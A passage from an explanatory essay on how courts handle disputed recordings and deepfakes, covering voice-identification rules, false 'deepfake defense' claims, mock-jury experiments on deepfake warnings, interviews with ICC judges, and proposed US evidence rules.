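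Several kinds of evidence can meet this standard. Someone who was in the room can testify that the recording matches what they heard, an engineer can explain that a call centre's system records accurately, or a witness who knows a person's voice can identify it on the recording. The witness identifying the voice needs no training and need not have heard the original conversation.

*United States v. Khalilian* shows how little the voice rule requires. Defence lawyers asked the court to exclude a voice recording because it could be a deepfake. Prosecutors replied that a witness familiar with the defendant's voice could identify it, and the judge indicated that this would probably be enough to admit the recording.

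The voice rule made sense when the main alternative to the defendant was another person who sounded like him. Barrington and colleagues' listeners typically judged every pair of genuine clips from one speaker to be the same voice, but did so for only 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices. They were therefore about nine times as likely to make an identification when the speaker was the same as when the second speaker was a soundalike. But they also accepted 83% of pairs that included a clone, so an identification was only about 1.2 times as likely for a genuine recording as for a clone.

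Suppose a judge thinks there is a 5% chance that a disputed recording is a clone (an invented figure). If a listener like these identifies the voice as the alleged speaker's, that chance falls only to about 4%. Phone company records of a call between the right people at the right time would lower it from 5% to about 0.5%, if we would expect such records for every genuine recording but only one clone in ten. The records would help less against a forger who knew about a real call and invented its contents.

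Barrington's listeners did not know the speakers, and a defendant's wife or business partner might do better. But experiments with celebrities' voices have given mixed results, and even someone who always recognizes a voice cannot tell from that alone whether the person spoke the words.

Under the silent witness theory, some courts also accept recordings that no witness can vouch for, if the process that made them seems reliable. *A Survey of Deep Fake Detection for Trial Courts* (2022) warns that a deepfake may get into evidence more easily in these courts, even if the other side objects.

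Investigators have developed other ways to check footage from the internet, where the person who posted a video often did not film it. *Can't believe your eyes*, by McDermott Rees and Koenig, describes how investigators examine the source's posting history, the file's technical data and the content itself. The content often matters most, because social media platforms routinely remove the data on when and where someone made a recording. Investigators can match buildings or lampposts in a video to satellite images and estimate the time from shadows, but a phone recording of two voices gives them far less to match.

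### When lawyers call genuine recordings fake

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, a driver's family wanted to use an interview in which Elon Musk praised the safety of Tesla's self-driving technology. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the interview was genuine, arguing that Musk's fame made him a likely target for deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people escape responsibility for what they really said. She provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the statements. Unlike voters and journalists, a court can make a speaker testify about whether a recording is genuine, and lying would risk a perjury charge.

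At Guy Reffitt's 2022 trial over the attack on the US Capitol, his lawyer suggested that some of the evidence might be fake. Besides recordings, the prosecution had testimony from Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the attack. The jury convicted Reffitt on all five charges.

Jenkins and colleagues list both among the few cases in which someone has tried to benefit from the liar's dividend in court, and say that none succeeded. As with political denials, such a list is likely to miss successful attempts. CivAI, an advocacy group focused on the dangers of AI, reports in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* that defence lawyers have begun to use what it calls the "deepfake defense".

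A false claim that a recording is fake can also cause harm before a case reaches a judge. McDermott Rees and Koenig point out that in the Pennsylvania cheerleading case, the teenagers in the videos had a reason to call them fake. Police believed the claim and wrongly accused a woman of making deepfakes. Courts' success in dismissing weak denials does not prevent such harm, and many criminal cases end without a trial.

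International courts have also rejected unsupported claims of fakery. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026), in *New evidence, new challenges*, describe how Russia objected to a photograph before the European Court of Human Rights because two versions of it existed. The court accepted an explanation for the two versions and held that "potential" fakery was far from showing that the picture was fabricated.

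At the International Criminal Court (ICC), the defence in the *Al Hassan* case, about crimes in Mali, challenged videos that nobody had formally authenticated. In 2024 the judges relied on the videos anyway, for four reasons:

- A witness recognised where some of them were filmed.
- An expert in matching images to places identified the same likely locations.
- Another expert used data in the files to show when someone had last modified them.
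- Other videos, which the court had authenticated, showed similar scenes.

None of these reasons depended on a judge's ability to see or hear that a video was real. Lawyers may also dispute authenticity less often than the debate suggests. McDermott and colleagues cite research by Hausknecht on national trials for international crimes, in which lawyers more often disputed what such material could show about the accused than whether it was genuine.

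### Fake recordings offered as evidence

The best-known case of fake audio comes from a British custody dispute, in which a mother offered a "heavily doctored recording" to portray the father as violent and keep him from his children (Livingston, 2025, *Deepfakes in the Courtroom*). *A Survey of Deep Fake Detection for Trial Courts* reports that experts found words in the file that the father had not used. The father's lawyer warned that most judges would never consider that a recording might be fake. The published descriptions show that someone altered the recording, but not that they used a voice clone.

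University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports a clearer case of AI fabrication. Plaintiffs in Alameda County, California, offered a deepfake video of a witness testifying, and the judge threw out the case and sanctioned them for intentionally submitting false evidence. In June 2026, Starling Lab described courtroom deepfakes as still a theoretical threat. The Alameda case makes that description too strong, but Pfefferkorn's main point, that fabricated evidence is unlikely to overwhelm the courts, may still be right.

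CivAI has found no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence. This is somewhat reassuring, but clients can deceive their lawyers, and people in family and small civil cases often represent themselves. Courts also cannot count fakes that nobody challenged.

### The TRUE mock trial

TRUE (Trust in User-generated Evidence) is a Swansea University project, running from 2022 to 2027, on whether people trust evidence that ordinary citizens record on their own devices. According to Swansea University's *The impact of deepfakes on trust in user-generated evidence* (2022), it combines legal analysis of trials with large online experiments and mock jury trials, and its length should let the team track how trust changes as fakes improve.

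In September 2023, the team staged a mock trial in London, described in 9BR Chambers' *Joshua Kern and Kirsty Sutherland appear as counsel in landmark mock trial*. Sir Howard Morrison, a former ICC judge, presided, and experienced barristers argued both sides. The fictional defendant was a Saudi air force pilot charged with intentionally attacking civilians in Sana'a, Yemen, on 7 May 2018. The prosecution alleged a "double-tap" strike, in which a plane bombs a place and returns to bomb it again during the rescue. The defence said the pilot made a single strike, at a presidential palace outside the city centre, when two Houthi leaders were there and no civilians were.

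The prosecution relied on a real video from Twitter that appeared to show the second bomb landing while rescuers tried to free someone from rubble. Nobody could say for certain who had filmed it. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which investigates events using public online material, testified as an expert, and the defence cross-examined him. Bellingcat and its partners had already run a mock hearing in 2021 on whether an English court should admit a real video of a strike on Sana'a that day. Bellingcat's *Mock Hearings* explains that courts in England and Wales had not fully tested how to treat such material.

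The team filmed the trial, showed it to mock jurors and analysed the language of their transcribed deliberations, including how they talked about trust. Jenkins and colleagues report that the juries generally accepted the video as genuine because they found the expert trustworthy and credible. Jurors mostly discussed whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and deepfakes and manipulation were not central to their discussions. Even when they accepted the expert's analysis, they hesitated to rely on the video because the person who made it could not testify.

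Jenkins and colleagues do not give the number of juries or their verdicts, so it is hard to judge how consistent the pattern was. The trial also gave jurors little reason to discuss deepfakes. According to 9BR Chambers, the defence questioned how far a jury could rely on online material from an unknown person, and the jurors had similar concerns. They might have discussed the video differently if the defence had called it AI-generated and brought its own expert. The trial shows that jurors don't necessarily start doubting genuine footage unprompted, but it did not test what happens when a lawyer urges them to.

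*Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* (McDermott Rees and Hausknecht, 2026) compares the mock jurors with international judges. Both groups wanted other evidence to support online material and considered who had produced the material and whether that person might be biased. They also saw expert testimony as crucial, although it remains unclear who qualifies as an expert. If jurors rely on an expert to judge a recording, a mistaken expert could lead them to accept a fake or reject a genuine one. The risk is greater for voices, since forensic laboratories have no robust way of detecting cloned speech.

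### Experiments on confessions and accusations

Nobody appears to have published an experiment, with either audio or video, that shows groups of mock jurors the same trial and varies only the deepfake allegation, the expert's testimony or the judge's instructions. Researchers would need such an experiment to measure how the allegation affects verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from people who watched a short clip and judged guilt on their own.

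Clark and Lewandowsky reported three such experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The second and third included genuine confessions as well as fake ones. In the second, 275 Americans learned about John Carter, a fictional local official, and most watched him admit on a hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some saw the original clip with an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw the original clip with a slot machine drowning out the incriminating words.

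Before the clip, viewers saw either no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. For the original clip, the specific warning was false. Viewers then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes") and explained their rating. The table shows the average rating and, in brackets, the share of viewers who thought him guilty because of the video.

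| Warning | Genuine confession | Deepfake confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 (89.7%) | 2.14 (86.5%) |
| General | 1.49 (82.1%) | 0.73 (62.5%) |
| Specific | 1.29 (65.8%) | 0.62 (47.1%) |

The control group's average was −0.29, close to "impossible to say". Flagging the genuine confession as a deepfake lowered the guilt rating by 0.89 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations calculated from the published figures. If twelve jurors resembled these viewers, about eleven would begin deliberating with the belief that the video showed Carter's guilt if they had seen no warning, compared with about eight if they had seen the false one. That difference could matter a great deal where a conviction needs a unanimous verdict.

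The general warning also lowered the rating for the genuine confession by 0.69 points, without making viewers significantly more likely to call the video fake. This supports the fear that a lawyer could weaken real evidence just by reminding jurors that deepfakes exist. But each group that saw the genuine clip had only about 39 people, and most of them still believed the confession.

The effect was weaker in the third experiment, in which 223 British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer admit to eating meat. Falsely flagging the genuine video lowered the average rating from 2.00 to 1.56, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.119). The warning barely changed how fake the video seemed to viewers, so they may not have believed the warning.

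Jurors might also keep believing a recording after learning that it is fake. Nearly half of the viewers in the second experiment relied on the deepfake confession despite the specific warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the set-up may partly explain this, because viewers knew that Carter was fictional and may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. In a real trial, jurors would know that a fake confession proves nothing about a real person, but they could still find it hard to forget.

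In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing and colleagues tested an accusation instead of a confession. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. In the second experiment, a narrator introduced her as either a respected local doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions.

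A warning that the video was probably a deepfake lowered guilt ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations when she was the doctor, but by only about 0.3 when she was the publicity seeker, whom viewers already trusted less. The warning and the attack on her character together removed only about half of the video's effect on guilt ratings. Lawyers often attack both a recording and the person in it during cross-examination, and this result suggests that a fake accusation could still influence jurors after both attacks. The experiment did not include a genuine witness, so it did not measure how much the same attacks would harm an honest one.

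In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. Spearing and colleagues expected viewers to trust the Indian accent less, but it led to slightly higher guilt ratings and made the video seem less fake. They suggest that British viewers may notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar. If so, jurors could more easily mistake a cloned voice for a real one when they seldom hear its accent.

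None of these experiments used a voice-only recording, so how jurors would treat a disputed phone call is unknown. Researchers have also done little to test the two remedies courts use most. *Hypothetical Courtroom* tested how people judged an expert witness who did or did not use AI, but the case did not depend on a disputed recording. Ribeiro (2026), in *Misinformation and the Jury*, proposes fuller instructions at the start of a trial, teaching aids and prompts to think about accuracy. However, an instruction that reminds jurors about deepfakes could weaken belief in genuine recordings, as the general warning did, so researchers would need to test it on both genuine and fake recordings.

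A fake could mislead witnesses and suspects as well as jurors. *AI-Generated Media and the Erosion of Trust in Legal Settings* finds no research that directly examines whether generative AI can distort memories or elicit false confessions. A witness who had seen a fake video of an event might sincerely remember the event as the video showed it, and their testimony could then seem to confirm the video.

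### What mock trials cannot show about real juries

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers, although some evidence suggests that they take the role very seriously. The Scottish Government notes that some studies have no deliberation, while others allow little time for it or use groups of six to eight people. In the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues, participants did not deliberate and finished in less than ten minutes. In a real jury, one person who remembers the phone records could persuade the rest to believe a recording, or one sceptic could spread doubt.

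The TRUE trial is closer to a real one, because people heard full arguments and discussed the evidence. But they watched a recording of the trial, knew that researchers were studying them, and knew that a mistake would not free a war criminal or imprison an innocent pilot. It is hard to check whether real British jurors talk about video in the same way. *A 'special' delivery* used 160 volunteers to study how jurors respond to screens and recorded testimony in rape trials. It explains that the Contempt of Court Act 1981 prohibited research into what real jurors say to one another. Later legislation has kept deliberations secret.

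Unlike the mock trial, lawyers' and judges' reports concern real verdicts, but nobody can rerun Reffitt's trial without his lawyer's suggestion that evidence was fake, or without his son's testimony, to see whether the verdict would change. The two kinds of evidence are most useful where they agree. In both, people gave a lot of weight to witnesses and other support for a recording.

### How judges expect to cope

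For the TRUE project, McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, one of them recently retired, between October 2022 and March 2025. The court has 18 judges. Nine of those interviewed already knew the word "deepfake", and two of the other three learned it from documents the researchers sent before the interview.

The judges did not think deepfakes would make it much easier for a party to have genuine evidence thrown out. One said that simply calling a video a deepfake would not be enough, and that a party needs a reasonable basis for claiming that someone has tampered with it. Almost all said it was important to know where evidence came from. One said no case would rest entirely on user-generated evidence and that courts should avoid relying on any single item.

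The judges disagreed about when a party must prove that a video is real. One thought that the party offering a video must show it is real and support it with testimony in court. Another thought that demanding technical proof for every video would waste time if the other side did not dispute it, and that judges should ask for proof when they have doubts. Under the second approach, an undisputed fake could be admitted as evidence if the defence lacked the money or time to examine it.

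Only one of the 12 judges wanted new rules on admitting evidence. The others relied largely on lawyers not to submit material they know is fake and to challenge fakes from the other side. Several said that deepfakes would simply have to be excluded. But the ICC lets parties submit evidence and considers its admissibility only at the end of the trial. Judges will therefore have watched a fake before they exclude it, and the experiments suggest that people cannot always disregard what they have seen. Judges' training may help them do so, but the interviews did not test this.

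The interviews are also about judges' expectations, mostly of video. Ten judges mentioned video when defining user-generated evidence, and only four mentioned audio. One judge thought the people who filmed the crimes in Timbuktu could not have made deepfakes. The same judge expected much more sophisticated material from the war in Ukraine, and so expected judges to be more demanding there.

### Whether the rules need to change

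In the United States, the former federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist and lawyer Maura Grossman have proposed a new rule for recordings that AI may have altered or fabricated. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), from an association of American court leaders, sets out how it would work:

1. The person challenging the recording must show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated it.
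2. If they succeed, the person offering it must show that its value as evidence outweighs the harm it could unfairly do to the challenger.

The proposal would reverse the usual balance. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Judges would normally admit a recording for which the two are about equal, but would have to exclude it under the proposal.

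In December 2025, NAPCO described the proposal as one of several that judicial committees were considering, and noted that some experts saw no need for change. Earlier that year, the federal committee on evidence rules had decided to hold a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve rather than publish it for comment. It did publish a separate proposal, Rule 707, on the reliability of machine output used in place of an expert's opinion. Such rules are slow to take effect because they need public comment, the Supreme Court's approval and time for Congress to object.

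*Deepfakes in Court* (2025) argues that judges can manage with the existing rules if they learn about the technology, hold a hearing before trial and use Rule 403 to keep doubtful material from the jury. It presents jurors who keep believing a fake after learning it is fake as a bigger concern than jurors who disbelieve everything. *Once the Jury Sees It, the Jury Can't Unsee It* raises the same concern and argues that judges should exclude fake videos before jurors see them. Clark and Lewandowsky's results support settling disputes over authenticity before trial, since a later instruction to ignore a fake would probably work only in part. Settling them early would also reduce the harm from baseless claims that genuine recordings are fake, as long as the judge could stop lawyers from repeating those claims to the jury.

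The opposite fear, that jurors will discount everything, has less support. Bare denials failed in the known court cases, and the TRUE juries accepted the video they saw. But those cases usually had witnesses, experts or other recordings to support the evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a genuine confession had no such support, and the general warning made people doubt it. Existing rules probably work well when a recording is one part of a larger case. They are much weaker when the case depends on a single phone recording and a witness who recognises the voice.

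The Grimm and Grossman proposal would help an innocent person in that situation, but it could also help a guilty one. A defendant would probably fail the first step if he only said that AI can clone voices, but he might pass it if he swore he had never said the words, at the risk of a perjury charge. The judge would then have to weigh a recording that is powerful evidence if genuine and very unfair if fake, without being able to tell which by listening.

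A hearing before trial would at least give both sides time to find the original file, the phone records and an expert. McDermott Rees and Koenig warn against relying on detection software, because it performs worse on poor-quality recordings and languages other than English. They also share Pfefferkorn's worry that jurors will give little weight to a video without technical proof. The University of Colorado Boulder report, by 20 experts, recommends special training for judges and jurors. Even with that training, a parent in a custody dispute who cannot afford a forensic examination may have only their own word against the recording.
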